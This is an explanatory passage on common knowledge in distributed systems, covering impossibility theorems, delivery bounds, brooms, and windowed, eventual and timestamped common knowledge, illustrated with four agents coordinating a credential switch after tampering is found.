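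This result explains why a group message may be no better than separate messages. Suppose A posts the alert on a channel for all four agents, and each copy arrives after its own delay. C did not know p before, so B can know that C knows p only after a chain of messages has run from C to B. A's post does not create such a chain, because every copy comes from A. B can see that A also addressed C and D, but B would learn just as much from a separate message that listed all the recipients. If C replies to everyone, B will know that C knows p once the reply arrives, but C will not know that B has received it.

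Common knowledge cannot change in this model. Each event is one agent sending a message, receiving one or doing something internally, and it leaves the other agents' records unchanged. By Lemma 2, the group's common knowledge stays the same if even one agent's record does. Chandy and Misra also prove that two agents cannot gain or lose knowledge of a fact at exactly the same time, which is a weaker condition than a change in common knowledge.

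So a channel described as "broadcast" may or may not be able to create common knowledge. In the logic of *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (2025), for example, agents broadcast every message to all agents, but each agent receives it individually. The theorem of Apt and colleagues about group channels instead requires a message to enter every member's record at the same moment. A group chat does not meet this condition if each agent reads it only when its own program next runs, even if everyone can see the membership list.

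### What the agents can rely on without messages

Theorems 5 and 7 do not rule out common knowledge of facts, such as the time, that would be common knowledge even if no message arrived. As Halpern and Moses remark, if all agents can read the same clock, then at 5 o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock.

Facts that designers build into the agents beforehand can also be common knowledge. Halpern and Moses compare them to the meaning of a red traffic light, which is common knowledge among licensed drivers. If the four agents have the same instructions in every situation the system could be in, those instructions are common knowledge. Matching instructions are not enough if B thinks that C might be running an older version, because then B does not know what C's instructions are.

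A shared clock and instructions can be enough for agents to switch credentials simultaneously. The following comparison is derived from Theorem 5, not taken from the literature. Assume the four agents share a clock and always follow their instructions, but messages between them may be lost.

Suppose permission to use the old credentials expires unconditionally at 17:00, and the instructions tell all four agents to switch at that moment, whatever happens. At 17:00, it is then common knowledge that all four are switching, even if they exchange no messages.

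The instructions now also let A extend the permission to 18:00 by sending a message to the others. Suppose A does so, and the message reaches C but not B. B switches at 17:00, C does not, and the service fails. Even if A never sends an extension, B does not know whether C will switch at 17:00, because A might have sent one that reached only C.

No exchange of acknowledgements can fix the renewable version. Suppose the agents must all switch together or not at all, and they do switch when A sends nothing. B cannot distinguish this from A sending an extension that reaches nobody, so B must switch in that case too, and so must everyone else. By Theorem 5, the switch would then be common knowledge even if every copy of the extension arrived. The agents would have to switch at 17:00 whether or not A sent an extension, so the extension would be useless.

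A final deadline restores common knowledge. If no extension can last beyond 18:00, then at 18:00 it is common knowledge that nobody may still use the old credentials, regardless of what A sent or who received it.

### Stopping by default

Renewable permissions work much better for actions that each agent can safely stop on its own. Suppose the agents need permission to install the package, and A renews it every hour as long as its checks find nothing wrong. When A discovers the tampering, it stops renewing the permission, and each agent stops installing when its current permission runs out.

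Here, B only needs to know whether its own permission is still valid, not anything about C or D. It can work this out from its record and a clock. The clock can be a few seconds off if that much extra use does no harm.

Missing messages also do less damage. If a renewal goes missing, B stops when it could have continued, whereas if the agents carry on until they receive an alert, a missing alert leaves B installing the tampered package. However, stopping by default means that A may have to wait up to an hour for the others to stop, unless it also sends an alert, and that anyone who can block A's messages can halt the work. It is also unsuitable where stopping alone is dangerous, as in the credential switch.

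### People and databases coordinate anyway

By the reasoning behind Theorem 8, people never gain common knowledge of anything new. Gonczarowski and Moses point out that, because internet delays fluctuate, no new idea raised in a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends. Even two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it, because the time their brains take to process what they see varies slightly. An obvious objection is that these results prove too much, since people do keep appointments and databases do record the same transaction at several sites.

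Halpern and Moses give two answers to this apparent paradox. They argue that most coordination does not have to be exactly simultaneous, so weaker states of knowledge tied to a time window or a clock reading are enough. They also argue that it can be safe to act as if a fact were common knowledge when, strictly speaking, it is not. Some philosophers go further and doubt that people need common knowledge at all.

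One way to justify treating an announcement as common knowledge is to use a simpler model of time. Fagin and colleagues return to the muddy children and suppose that each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process what the father says. His announcement never becomes common knowledge in this detailed model, but it does in a simpler one where everyone hears him in the same round. The same rule for answering his questions solves the puzzle in both models, so the simpler one is good enough for this purpose. It would not be if the children also had to answer at exactly the same instant.

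Halpern and Moses call their second justification internal knowledge consistency. Agents may hold beliefs that are sometimes false, as long as they never receive information that contradicts them. More precisely, there must be a restricted set of possible histories in which all these beliefs are true, and every record that an agent could ever have must occur in some history in that set. For the muddy children, the set consists of the histories in which they all hear their father simultaneously. If no child can ever discover that they did not, the children can safely reason as if they did.

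R2 and D2 could adopt the same attitude. R2 would treat the message as common knowledge on sending it, and D2 on receiving it. R2 would be wrong for up to one second. Halpern and Moses compare this to the "window of vulnerability" in a database, when some sites have recorded a transaction and others have not. The sites' records agree again once every site has recorded the transaction.

A false belief can cause failures even when the agents' beliefs are internally consistent, meaning that the agents receive no information that contradicts them. If R2 switches credentials when it sends the message, the service may reject its requests for a second, whether or not R2 ever learns why. An error message from the service could reveal that D2 had not yet switched, which would make the beliefs inconsistent.

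The definition is weaker still when messages can go missing. Suppose A sends B a single alert that a package has been tampered with, then treats the alert's content as common knowledge. If the alert never arrives and A never finds out, A's record is the same as if it had arrived, and B's record is the same as if A had never sent it. Nothing contradicts A's belief, so the definition is satisfied, but B keeps installing the tampered package.

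Uncertain delay is often much less harmful than loss. Gonczarowski and Moses describe two generals who want to attack at sundown if conditions are right. Each must start preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be right and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. The generals have no accurate clocks and can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown. They do not gain common knowledge of the conditions, in the strict sense, before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But the first general can safely start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the second when the emissary arrives, because both will be ready at sundown. If the emissary might never arrive, the first general could end up attacking alone.

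## How deadlines and a shared clock let point-to-point links suffice

R2 and D2 knew that no message took longer than a second, yet the sending of a message never became common knowledge between them because they had no shared clock. Suppose instead that they share a clock, and R2 writes the sending time, 12:00:00, on the message. The message must arrive by 12:00:01. At that time, both know when it was sent, how long it can take and what time it is, and each knows that the other knows these things. The sending is therefore common knowledge.

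Deadlines and a shared clock also work across a whole network. On the line A–B–C–D, they let B and D switch credentials together, even though each message goes to only one agent.

### A network with deadlines

The doctoral thesis *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (Ben-Zvi, 2011) gives the fullest account of a theory that Ben-Zvi and Moses developed together. In their model, every link has a delivery bound, a known maximum time that a message can take. A message may arrive earlier, but nobody can predict when. Time advances in whole steps, here seconds. Every message takes at least one step, and no message is lost.

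Every agent's record includes the current time and a copy of the network with all its delivery bounds, so the time and the network are common knowledge. The agents also follow an agreed protocol, a fixed set of rules that determines what each agent sends and does based on its record.

The theory deals with events that nobody can foresee, such as A's discovery of the tampering. Agents can know about predictable events without communicating. In Ben-Zvi and Moses's example, Alice knows at 10 pm that Bob is in bed because he always goes to sleep by 9:30.

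### What a missing message reveals

If a message has not arrived by its deadline, the recipient knows it was never sent. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) credits this idea to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who treated the absence of a message as a "null message".

Suppose A must send B and C an all-clear every second until it finds tampering, and each link delivers messages within two seconds. The all-clear for second 7 is due by second 9. If it has not arrived by then, B knows that A had found tampering by second 7, even though nobody has sent a message since the discovery. C has also missed its all-clear and can infer that B did too, so C knows that B knows about the tampering.

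Silence can also mean that all is well. It could not in the model of Apt and colleagues, because A was free to keep quiet. But if the protocol requires A to report tampering at once, and the deadline passes without a report, the recipient knows that A had found no tampering by the time it would have had to send one. Goren and Moses (2018) point out in *Silence* that a whole network can use this without sending any messages. If every agent must tell all the others when its own check fails, and nobody does, everyone learns that all the checks have passed.

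### Centipedes and nested knowledge

Deadlines also let one agent learn what another knows without hearing from it. In Ben-Zvi's main example, Charlie's bank account is frozen. Once Charlie deposits money, Bob at the bank will reactivate the account, and Alice can then cash a cheque from Charlie. If she tries too early, she pays a fine, so she needs to know that Bob knows about the deposit.

Charlie deposits the money on day 0 and writes to Alice and Bob. A letter to Bob takes at most 10 days. Bob's letter arrives on day 2 and Alice's on day 4, but Alice cannot tell that Bob has his. She has to wait until day 10, by which time it must have arrived.

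Alice can act sooner if Charlie also writes to Susan, Bob's supervisor. Susan gets his letter on day 3 and writes to Bob and Alice. Her letters take at most 4 days to reach Bob, so he will know by day 7. When Susan's letter reaches Alice on day 8, Alice can cash the cheque immediately.

In a third version, Susan writes to Alice every day *until* she hears of the deposit, which happens on day 2. Her letters to Alice take at most 5 days. By day 7 Alice has received no letter written on day 2, so she knows that Susan had heard of the deposit by day 2 and that Bob must have heard by day 6. Alice can cash the cheque on day 7, although no letter has told her about the deposit.

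The general pattern is a centipede. Its body is a chain of *moments*, where a moment is an agent at a particular time, such as (Susan, day 3). The chain starts with the event and ends with the agent whose knowledge is in question, and news travels along it through messages or informative silences. The legs run from moments in the body to the other agents in the nested statement. Each leg is a guarantee, based on delivery bounds alone, that news leaving that moment will reach the agent by the time in question. In the second version, the body runs from Charlie to Susan to Alice, and the one leg runs from (Susan, day 3) to Bob.

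More formally, suppose an unforeseen event happens to agent i₀ at time t, and at a later time t′ the statement "i_k knows that i_(k−1) knows that … i₁ knows of the event" is true. Then there are moments θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_k such that

- θ₀ is i₀ at time t, and θ_k is i_k at time t′;
- news travels from each moment to the next;
- for every h from 1 to k−1, news that leaves θ_h is certain to reach i_h by time t′.

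This holds for every protocol. If the links have no delivery bounds, the only guarantee left is that an agent keeps the information it already has, so no leg extends to another agent. The centipede then becomes the chain of messages that Chandy and Misra found for systems without clocks.

### Brooms and common knowledge

A broom is a centipede in which all the legs start from the same moment. News of the event reaches some agent j at time s, and the delivery bounds guarantee that it can then reach every member of the group by time t′. The thesis and the earlier papers call this pattern a "centibroom".

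Ben-Zvi gives the example of two newspapers that must publish a leaked secret simultaneously or not at all. The source writes to both papers and to an intermediary, who also writes to both. On day 3 both papers have the secret, and by day 7 each knows that the other has it. They still have to wait until day 9 to publish, because that is the first day on which the intermediary's messages are certain to have reached both.

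Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that a group can gain common knowledge of an unforeseen event only if there is a broom. The proof turns an endless list of knowledge statements into a finite pattern by counting. Here it is for A, B, C and D, d seconds after the event:

1. If the event is common knowledge, every nested statement about it is true, however long. Take one that goes through all four agents in a fixed order, d+1 times over.
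2. This statement requires a centipede that serves the four agents in the same order, d+1 times over.
3. News needs at least a second to get from one agent to another, so two different moments in the body cannot fall in the same second. The body therefore has at most d+1 different moments.
4. These moments have to serve 4(d+1) places in the statement, so at least one of them serves four places in a row. Those four places belong to A, B, C and D, and that moment forms a broom.

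A broom is also sufficient if the agents follow the *full-information protocol*, in which every agent sends its whole record to all its neighbours at every step. For example, if A learns p at second 0 on the line A–B–C–D, and each link takes at most two seconds, A's record from that moment is certain to reach B by second 2, C by second 4 and D by second 6.

Let q be the statement "it is now second 6, and A knew p at second 0". Whenever q is true, all four clocks show second 6 and all four agents have A's record from second 0, so everyone knows q. As with the simultaneous switch, it follows that everyone knows that everyone knows q, and so on without end. So q is common knowledge, and so is the fact that A found the tampering.

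Unlike the two generals, the agents don't need to confirm receipt, because the passing of the deadline settles the matter for everyone at once.

### How long the agents have to wait

If B hears the alert at second 1, its news reaches A and C within two seconds and D within four. The moment (B, 1) therefore forms a broom that ends at second 5, so the four agents need not wait until second 6.

No pattern of delays on this line can make p common knowledge before second 6. C could hear at second 2 at the earliest, and a message from C can take up to four seconds to reach A, which gives second 6. D could know p as early as second 3, so all four agents may know p for two seconds before it becomes common knowledge.

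*The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2013) gives the general rule. For each agent j, let Rad(j) be the time within which news from j is guaranteed to reach every other agent by the quickest guaranteed routes. If j hears the news at time s, the news can be common knowledge by s + Rad(j). The group has to wait until the smallest such sum among the agents that have heard. After the discovery, this wait is never longer than the finder's own Rad, because the discovery is the first moment from which a broom can start.

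Applied to four agents with a two-second bound on every link, the rule gives the following times, which are worked out here and do not appear in the paper:

| Links | Who finds the tampering at second 0 | Common knowledge at the latest | At the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A–B–C–D | A | Second 6 | Second 5 |
| Line A–B–C–D | B | Second 4 | Second 4 |
| Star with B as the hub | A | Second 4 | Second 3 |
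| Star with A as the hub | A | Second 2 | Second 2 |
| All six pairs | Any agent | Second 2 | Second 2 |

In the star network with B as the hub, A needs up to four seconds to reach C and D through B. If B hears of the discovery at second 1, it needs only two more seconds to reach everyone. When A is the hub and also makes the discovery, the three extra links in the all-pairs network save no time. They help when another agent makes the discovery, since D, for example, could write to B and C directly instead of going through A.

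Smaller groups can reach common knowledge sooner. On the line, A and B have it by second 2, and A, B and C have it by second 4. Ben-Zvi compares this to a radio broadcast or a flood of forwarded messages, whose contents become common knowledge within a growing circle.

The agents don't have to send their whole records every second to reach these times. Ben-Zvi and Moses designed a leaner protocol for a different task, in which all the machines in a network record their state at the same instant. For the credential switch it would work like this:

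1. An agent that learns of the tampering at second s calculates s + Rad for itself.
2. It compares the result with any switch time it has received and keeps the earliest.
3. If this is earlier than the time it had before, it sends the new time to all its neighbours.
4. Each agent switches when the clock reaches the time it holds.

On the line, A first proposes second 6. If B hears at second 1, it proposes second 5, and this proposal is certain to reach A and C by second 3 and D by second 5. A proposed time always leaves enough room for the proposal to reach everyone, so every agent learns of the earliest one in time. Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that no protocol lets the agents act sooner, whatever the delays turn out to be.

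### Staggered and ordered actions

The agents can also coordinate actions that are a fixed time apart. In *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination*, this requires a broom with uneven legs, which reach different agents by different times. Suppose A, B and C on the line must switch together, and D must switch exactly two seconds later. News from A is certain to reach C by second 4 and D by second 6, so A, B and C can switch at second 4 and D at second 6.

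In other tasks, several groups act one after another, and the members of each group act together. Ben-Zvi and Moses adapt Chwe's stages of adopters to a revolt in Roman Judea. After an instigator rises, the hardliners rise together, then the unsatisfied masses, then the supporters of the old regime. When a later group acts, it must have common knowledge that the earlier group has common knowledge of the uprising, and so on back to the instigator. This requires a broom for each group, and news must also travel from the centre of each broom to the centre of the next. Since 2013, Ben-Zvi and Moses have called the single structure a "broom" and this chain of them a "centibroom".

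### When finitely many levels are enough

Under the full-information protocol, the endless list E p, E^2 p, E^3 p and so on can be cut short. Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that, d time steps after an unforeseen event, a group G with |G| members has common knowledge of it if it has reached

(|G| − 1)(d − 1) + 2

levels of mutual knowledge. For four agents after three steps, this is 3 × 2 + 2 = 8. If E^8 p holds at that point, so does C p.

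The proof is a sharper version of the counting argument for brooms. If the discovery already forms a broom, there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise, the proof uses a statement with eight levels that goes through the four agents in turn. Its centipede has seven places to fill before the last agent, and only two moments strictly between the event and the present can fill them. One of these moments must therefore fill at least four places in a row, which makes it the centre of a broom.

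The number of levels cannot be lowered in general, because Ben-Zvi and Moses construct networks in which a group has one level fewer but lacks common knowledge. The number grows with both time and group size. The earlier result does not explain this limit, because it assumes that agents have finitely many possible records, and under this protocol the records keep growing.

Other protocols have no such limit. In Ben-Zvi's counterexample, A has links to B and C, each with a one-second delivery bound, and holds a number k that B and C do not know. When A finds the tampering, it sends one of them an alert with k and the other an alert with k−1, so that B always gets the odd number and C the even one. If k is 0, C gets 0 and B gets nothing.

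Suppose k is 3, so B receives 3 and C receives 2. C cannot rule out that k is 2, in which case B would have received 1. B would then be unable to rule out that k is 1 and that C received 0. C, having received 0, would be unable to rule out that B received nothing. The two agents therefore have E^3 p but not E^4 p. If A had started with a million, B and C would have reached a million levels after two messages and one second, but still without common knowledge.

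The delivery bounds allow a broom here, since A can reach both agents within a second. But a broom only makes common knowledge possible, and in this protocol A sometimes misses that opportunity by leaving B out.

### Why this does not contradict the shared-channel theorem

Apt and colleagues proved that a group can gain common knowledge only through a message on a channel that includes all its members, while Ben-Zvi and Moses obtain it on a line of pairwise links. Ben-Zvi and Moses attribute the difference to the protocols that each model allows. Their model includes the protocol explicitly, so agents can reason from what the others are required to do. The theorem of Apt and colleagues is correct for the restricted class of protocols that their model covers.

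The proof of the shared-channel theorem starts by removing C's message to D, a change A cannot detect. With an obligation to forward, a delivery bound and a shared clock, this step fails at second 6. A then knows that B and C had to pass the alert on and that the time for doing so has run out, so A can rule out every situation in which D has still heard nothing.

If the messages are slow, the removal step still works at second 5, because C's message to D could still be on its way and A would have the same record whether or not it had arrived. Common knowledge appears as soon as the removal becomes impossible.

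All three conditions are necessary for this argument. If C could keep the alert to itself, or if its message could take any length of time, A could never rule out that D was uninformed. Without a shared clock, the agents might disagree about whether second 6 had come.

### If the delivery bounds are wrong

Ben-Zvi calls the model's assumptions "pretty strong" and says the next cases to study are those with no global clock, incomplete knowledge of the network, or failures.

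Setting the delivery bound too high only causes delay. With ten seconds per link instead of two, the agents on the line may have to wait 30 seconds. Setting it too low is dangerous, because a message can then arrive after the agents have acted. If C's message to D takes three seconds instead of two, and the earlier messages take the full two, D hears at second 7. By then the others have already switched, having followed the protocol with no sign that anything was wrong.

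The bound also has to cover delays outside the network. If D's program checks for messages only once a minute, the bound has to include an extra minute, because an alert can wait up to a minute before it enters D's record.

Knowing the bounds privately is not enough either. Suppose B has an old configuration file that lists a three-second bound for the link between C and D. B then expects common knowledge at second 7, while the others expect it at second 6. If the agents have to discover the bounds as they go, each also needs to learn what the others have discovered. Ben-Zvi leaves this problem open.

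### If messages can go missing

Resending a message bounds its delivery time only if there is a limit on how many copies in a row can be lost. When messages can be lost, an agent that receives nothing by the deadline also can't tell whether one was sent.

Only the links leading out from a broom's centre need guaranteed delivery times. The news may reach the centre by any route and after any delay. Suppose B is the hub of a star, its messages to the other three always arrive within two seconds, and only B may set the switch time. A's link to B can then be slow or lose messages. If the alert reaches B at second 40, it is common knowledge by second 42. If it never reaches B, the agents all keep using keys that may have leaked, but no agent switches alone.

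### If the clocks differ or an agent disobeys

The agents can have common knowledge of the discovery, in the strict sense, only if their clocks agree exactly. If the clocks might differ by even a millisecond, the agents can still reach a weaker state that is enough for them to act within a few milliseconds of each other.

Obedience matters most where the agents draw conclusions from silence. Goren and Moses study agents that may crash (stop and send nothing more) while the links stay reliable. Suppose A must write to D whenever A's check fails. D can then conclude from silence that the check passed, provided A cannot crash. Otherwise, D can conclude only that the check passed or A has crashed. That may still be useful, for instance if D is allowed to abandon an update in either case.

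D can do better if at most f agents may crash. It then needs f + 1 agents, each of which must write to D if the package is unsound. If none of them writes by the deadline, at least one is working and has nothing to report, so the package is sound. Goren and Moses call such a group a "silent choir". With at most one crash, A and C could form one for D if each would detect the tampering on its own.

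Forwarding poses a similar problem, in addition to taking longer than direct messages. On the line, p becomes common knowledge only if everyone can be certain that A will report the discovery and that B and C will both pass it on. If all pairs are connected and A writes to everyone directly, they need this certainty only about A.

Designers can have ordinary code around each language model forward every alert, record the agreed time, and make the switch when the clock reaches it.

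## Common knowledge within a time window, eventually, or at a clock reading

Agents whose clocks or messages are even slightly unpredictable cannot gain strict common knowledge of an alert, but they can gain weaker kinds that are enough for many joint actions. Halpern and Moses define three of these by replacing E in the fixed-point equation C p = E(p and C p). E means that everyone knows at the same moment, while the replacements let the agents know at different times. Each kind is again the greatest, or least demanding, solution of its equation.

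### Within a time window

Let E^ε p mean that each agent knows p at some moment in an interval of ε seconds that includes the present. Common knowledge within a window of ε seconds, written C^ε p, is the greatest solution of X = E^ε(p and X). When C^ε p holds, each agent knows both p and C^ε p at some moment in the window.

A group channel yields C^ε p if all copies of a message arrive within ε seconds of one another. Suppose A's alert takes between two and five seconds to reach each of B, C and D. When B receives it, B knows that the other copies arrive within three seconds of its own, and that C and D can reason the same way. From the first arrival on, p is common knowledge within a three-second window. If B, C and D act on receipt, and A acts two seconds after sending, all four act within three seconds of one another.

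The sender can sometimes narrow the window by waiting. R2's message to D2 arrives either at once or after one second. If R2 acts on sending and D2 on receipt, they may act a second apart. If R2 instead acts half a second after sending, they always act half a second apart.

Agents need C^ε to be certain of acting within ε seconds of one another, just as they need strict common knowledge to act simultaneously. Halpern and Moses give the example of protocols in which all working machines decide on the same value within a fixed time of one another. Once the first machine decides, the decision is common knowledge within that window.

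C^ε p implies only that p is true at some moment within ε seconds of now, not that p is true now. For example, in a one-second window centered on noon, agents with a shared clock all know "it is before noon" during the first half and all know the opposite during the second. The statement that someone tampered with the package avoids this problem because, once true, it stays true.

### Eventually

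If a channel delivers every group message to every member but sets no time limit on delivery, the agents can still gain eventual common knowledge, C^◇ p. Here E^◇ p means that each agent knows p at some time, whether past, present or future, and C^◇ p is the greatest solution of X = E^◇(p and X). An agent that receives the alert knows that the others have received it or will receive it. Eventual common knowledge supports actions that everyone must take sooner or later if anyone does, such as deleting the tampered package from old backups.

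For eventual common knowledge, the fixed-point definition and the endless list of levels are not equivalent. Suppose the two generals acknowledge each other's messages forever, and every messenger happens to get through. They reach every finite level at some time, so "everyone will at some time know that everyone will at some time know" is true however often one repeats it. But they never have eventual common knowledge, because the messengers could have gone missing. Joint action depends on the fixed point, so the generals still cannot attack safely.

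Strict common knowledge implies common knowledge within a time window ε, for every ε. Common knowledge within one window implies common knowledge within any wider window, and both the strict and windowed forms imply eventual common knowledge. Gonczarowski notes in the thesis *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (2012) that with a window of zero seconds, the agents must act at exactly the same time.

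### Why a window needs a delivery bound

Theorem 11 in Halpern and Moses's paper shows that a channel with no delivery bound cannot create common knowledge within any time window, even a day-long one. The proof removes messages one at a time, like that of Theorem 5. Suppose a rule makes A and B act within a day of each other once A has found tampering, and the last message to arrive before they acted went to B. That message could have arrived more than a day after A acted, so B would have had to act without it. Repeating this step removes every message, and B then acts whether or not A has found anything.

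If messages can be lost, they cannot create even eventual common knowledge of a fact unless the agents would also have had it with no messages arriving. This condition still allows the failure of a link to become common knowledge. Suppose R2 and D2 have synchronised clocks and send each other an "OK" every second, but only as long as every earlier "OK" has arrived on time. If one of R2's goes missing, D2 notices within a second and stops sending, and R2 notices the silence a second later. The failure thus becomes common knowledge within a one-second window, even though the link does not guarantee that any message will arrive.

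R2 could raise an alarm by withholding an "OK". D2 would learn only that R2 had raised the alarm or a message had gone missing, so this method suits responses where a false alarm does little harm.

### At a clock reading

E^T p means that each agent knows p when its own clock reads T. Timestamped common knowledge, C^T p, is the greatest solution of X = E^T(p and X). It requires a known bound on delivery time, a known limit on how far the clocks can differ, and a message that carries its sending time.

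Suppose A sends the alert to all four agents when its clock reads 12:00:00, and the alert includes that time. Suppose also that it is common knowledge that every copy arrives within 5 seconds, that any two clocks are within 0.5 seconds of each other, and that the clocks run at the right speed over such a short period.

1. The last copy arrives by the time A's clock reads 12:00:05.
2. At that moment, no other clock reads later than 12:00:05.5. So each agent has the alert by the time its own clock reads 12:00:05.5.
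3. At that reading, each agent knows that A sent the alert. It also knows that the others know this when their clocks show the same reading, that they know the same about everyone else, and so on.

The alert is therefore timestamped common knowledge with T = 12:00:05.5. If all four agents act when their own clocks read T, they act within half a second of one another. For example, if B's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead of A's and C's is 0.2 seconds behind A's, B acts when A's clock reads 12:00:05.2 and C acts when A's clock reads 12:00:05.7.

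They could not safely choose 12:00:05 instead, because if B's clock were half a second ahead of A's, B's copy might arrive when B's clock already read 12:00:05.5.

Without the timestamp, A could act when it sends the message and the others when they receive it, which might put them five seconds apart. With the timestamp, the gap depends on the accuracy of the clocks instead of the variation in delivery times, but everyone has to wait as long as the slowest possible delivery would take.

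Theorem 12 says what timestamped common knowledge amounts to for clocks of different quality:

| What is certain about the clocks | What C^T p gives the agents |
|---|---|
| They all show the same time | Strict common knowledge of p at time T |
| They are within ε seconds of one another | Common knowledge of p within a window of ε seconds |
| Each reads T at some time | Eventual common knowledge of p |

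T can be a point in a protocol as well as a time of day. Many protocols run in numbered phases, and "the end of phase 2" can serve as a clock reading even if the agents reach it at different moments. The time between their actions then depends on how far apart they finish the phase.

### How much mismatch the credential switch must tolerate

With the stamped alert, the service must handle up to half a second in which some agents use new keys and others use old ones. If the service's clock is also within half a second of each agent's, the service should accept both sets of keys from 12:00:05 to 12:00:06 on its clock, and old keys a little longer if requests take time to arrive.

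If the service cannot accept mixed keys but can tolerate a short pause, each agent can stop using its old key at 12:00:05.5 and start using the new one at 12:00:06. The last agent will then have stopped using the old key by the time the first starts using the new one. Only a service that can tolerate neither mixed keys nor a pause needs strict common knowledge.

Agents that act on receipt do so at most five seconds apart, so even without clocks they would easily all act within the ten-minute overlap considered earlier. But a long overlap gives anyone who has stolen the old keys more time to use them. If message delivery time has no upper bound, no fixed overlap is certain to be long enough, so the service would have to accept each agent's old key until that agent had switched.

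### Different limits for different agents

A single window applies the same limit to all agents, but some tasks require different limits for different pairs. Gonczarowski and Moses (2013), in *Timely Common Knowledge*, describe a robotic car wash. One robot washes the left side of a car in four minutes, and another washes the right side in six. A third must start drying after both have finished, but within five minutes of the first one finishing. The left robot may therefore start at most three minutes before the right one and at most seven minutes after it.

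They give each robot its own fact to know. The left robot's fact is that it knows the car has arrived, that the right robot's fact holds no later than three minutes from now, and that the dryer's holds no later than nine minutes from now. The other robots' facts are similar, with their own limits. These facts are defined by linked equations, whose greatest solution is timely common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the robots can meet all the limits if and only if they attain timely common knowledge, and that each robot should start as soon as its own fact holds. No other rule based on the same messages lets any of them start sooner.

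The robots may attain this even when the car's arrival can never become strict common knowledge. Suppose each robot privately notices the car within two minutes of its arrival. The right robot can start as soon as it notices the car, the left robot two minutes after noticing it, and the dryer eight minutes after noticing it. The same kind of problem arises when a rollback must begin between two seconds and one minute after B stops installing.

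### Building each agent's timing into the definition

A decade later, in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses redefined common knowledge so that agents need not have it at the same moment. Each agent has an event, such as sending or receiving the alert, that it recognises when it happens. They replaced E p with the statement that every agent's event happens at some time and that, whenever it does, that agent knows p. The greatest solution of the resulting equation describes a whole history instead of one moment. In such a history, p is common knowledge between A as it sends the alert and B as it receives it.

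The agents need their events to *co-occur*, meaning that in every possible history either all the events happen or none does. Suppose one of the events happens only in histories where p is true. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the events then always bring common knowledge of p, in the new sense, if and only if they co-occur. In their example, a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver a note. If pigeons always arrive, the note's contents are common knowledge between the sender when sending it and the recipient when receiving it.

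For the four agents, delay therefore doesn't prevent eventual common knowledge, but uncertainty about recipients does. If A always alerts B, C and D together and every copy arrives eventually, the sending and the three receipts either all happen or none do. If A might have written to B alone, B can receive the alert without C ever receiving it, so three private alerts still don't create eventual common knowledge.

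The definition does not limit how far apart in time the events are. If timing matters, the fact the agents know must include it, as in "the package is unsound and all our events happen before 18:00". Timestamped common knowledge is the special case where each agent's event is its clock reaching T.

Gonczarowski and Moses apply their definition to games in which two generals must attack by different deadlines and a failed attack carries an infinite penalty. In one game, the first general must attack by step 49 and the second by step 99. The first general's message can take up to 100 steps, but a reply takes at most three. So the second general attacks only if the message arrives early enough for a reply to get back by step 49, and the first attacks only when that reply arrives. The second general needs no confirmation, because the reply always arrives in time. In the best safe strategy for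 every game of this family, the generals share all they know, and each attacks upon learning that they have common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are right and that both events come early enough.

The new definition also preserves a well-known consequence of the old one. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge that their current estimates of a claim's probability differ. Gonczarowski and Moses prove the counterpart for people who form their estimates at different times, provided that the claim's truth does not change over time.

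The earlier impossibility results for strict common knowledge still hold. The new kind is also unattainable when messages may be lost, since A can then send a message that B never receives. Gonczarowski and Moses do not count this as a defect, because coordination does fail in such cases. The new kind gives a single account of the many tasks that need mutual certainty but not simultaneity.

### What readers of a shared log know

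An append-only log, to which agents can add entries but from which they cannot remove any, resembles the shared memory in which all knowledge is common knowledge. The resemblance is imperfect if each agent reads its own copy and the copies differ. Halpern and Pass (2017), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, study this problem for blockchains, the kind of log behind Bitcoin, where even the latest entries in a copy may still change. They call an agent honest if it has followed the protocol ever since it joined, and they consider two conditions:

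- **Consistency.** If one removes the last T entries from an honest agent's copy, the rest forms the beginning of every honest agent's copy, now and at all later times.
- **Growth.** If an honest agent's copy has N entries, every honest agent's copy has at least N entries from Δ seconds later onwards.

Suppose T is 6 and Δ is 10 seconds. B's copy has 100 entries, and A's alert is number 94. By consistency, every honest copy already contains the alert in the same place. By growth, every honest copy will have at least 100 entries within 10 seconds. All honest agents will then see at least six entries after the alert, as B does now.

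Consistency alone would not be enough. If C's copy stopped growing at 96 entries, C would have the alert but could not tell whether the alert was permanent.

When both conditions hold, an entry that is old enough on one honest agent's copy is common knowledge among the honest agents in a form close to the windowed kind. Within Δ seconds, and from then on, every honest agent knows that the entry is old enough on its own copy, knows that within Δ seconds and from then on every honest agent will know this, and so on. This includes honest agents that join later, which ordinary windowed common knowledge does not cover. An agent may have broken the protocol through a fault it did not notice, so "knows" here means that the agent knows the statement is true if the agent itself is honest.

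Halpern and Pass knew of no blockchain that guarantees both conditions. Bitcoin's protocol meets them with high probability if a majority of participants are honest and the difficulty of adding entries suits the longest possible network delay. The conclusion then holds only in histories where the protocol works as intended. Such a history is very likely at the outset, but an agent may later receive evidence that it is not in one.

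The two conditions also do not ensure that A can get its alert into the log. That requires liveness, the property that an honest agent's entry appears in the log within a set time.

If each agent switches credentials when its own copy of the alert is old enough, the agents may switch up to ten seconds apart. If they have good clocks, the alert can instead specify a later time for the switch, which again reduces the gap to the difference between their clocks.

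A log on one reliable server that never changes or deletes an entry is simpler. The agents don't need to wait for later entries, so T can be 0, and Δ is the longest time an agent may take to fetch the latest version. An agent that reads the alert then knows the others will have read it within Δ seconds, provided they check the log that often.

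## Finite levels of knowledge and common belief short of certainty

When messages can get lost, no finite number of levels of mutual knowledge is enough for a joint action that must never fail. Many agents that can tolerate a small risk can still act together, but their success depends on how confident each is that the others will act, and extra levels of mutual knowledge can lower that confidence.

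### The electronic mail game

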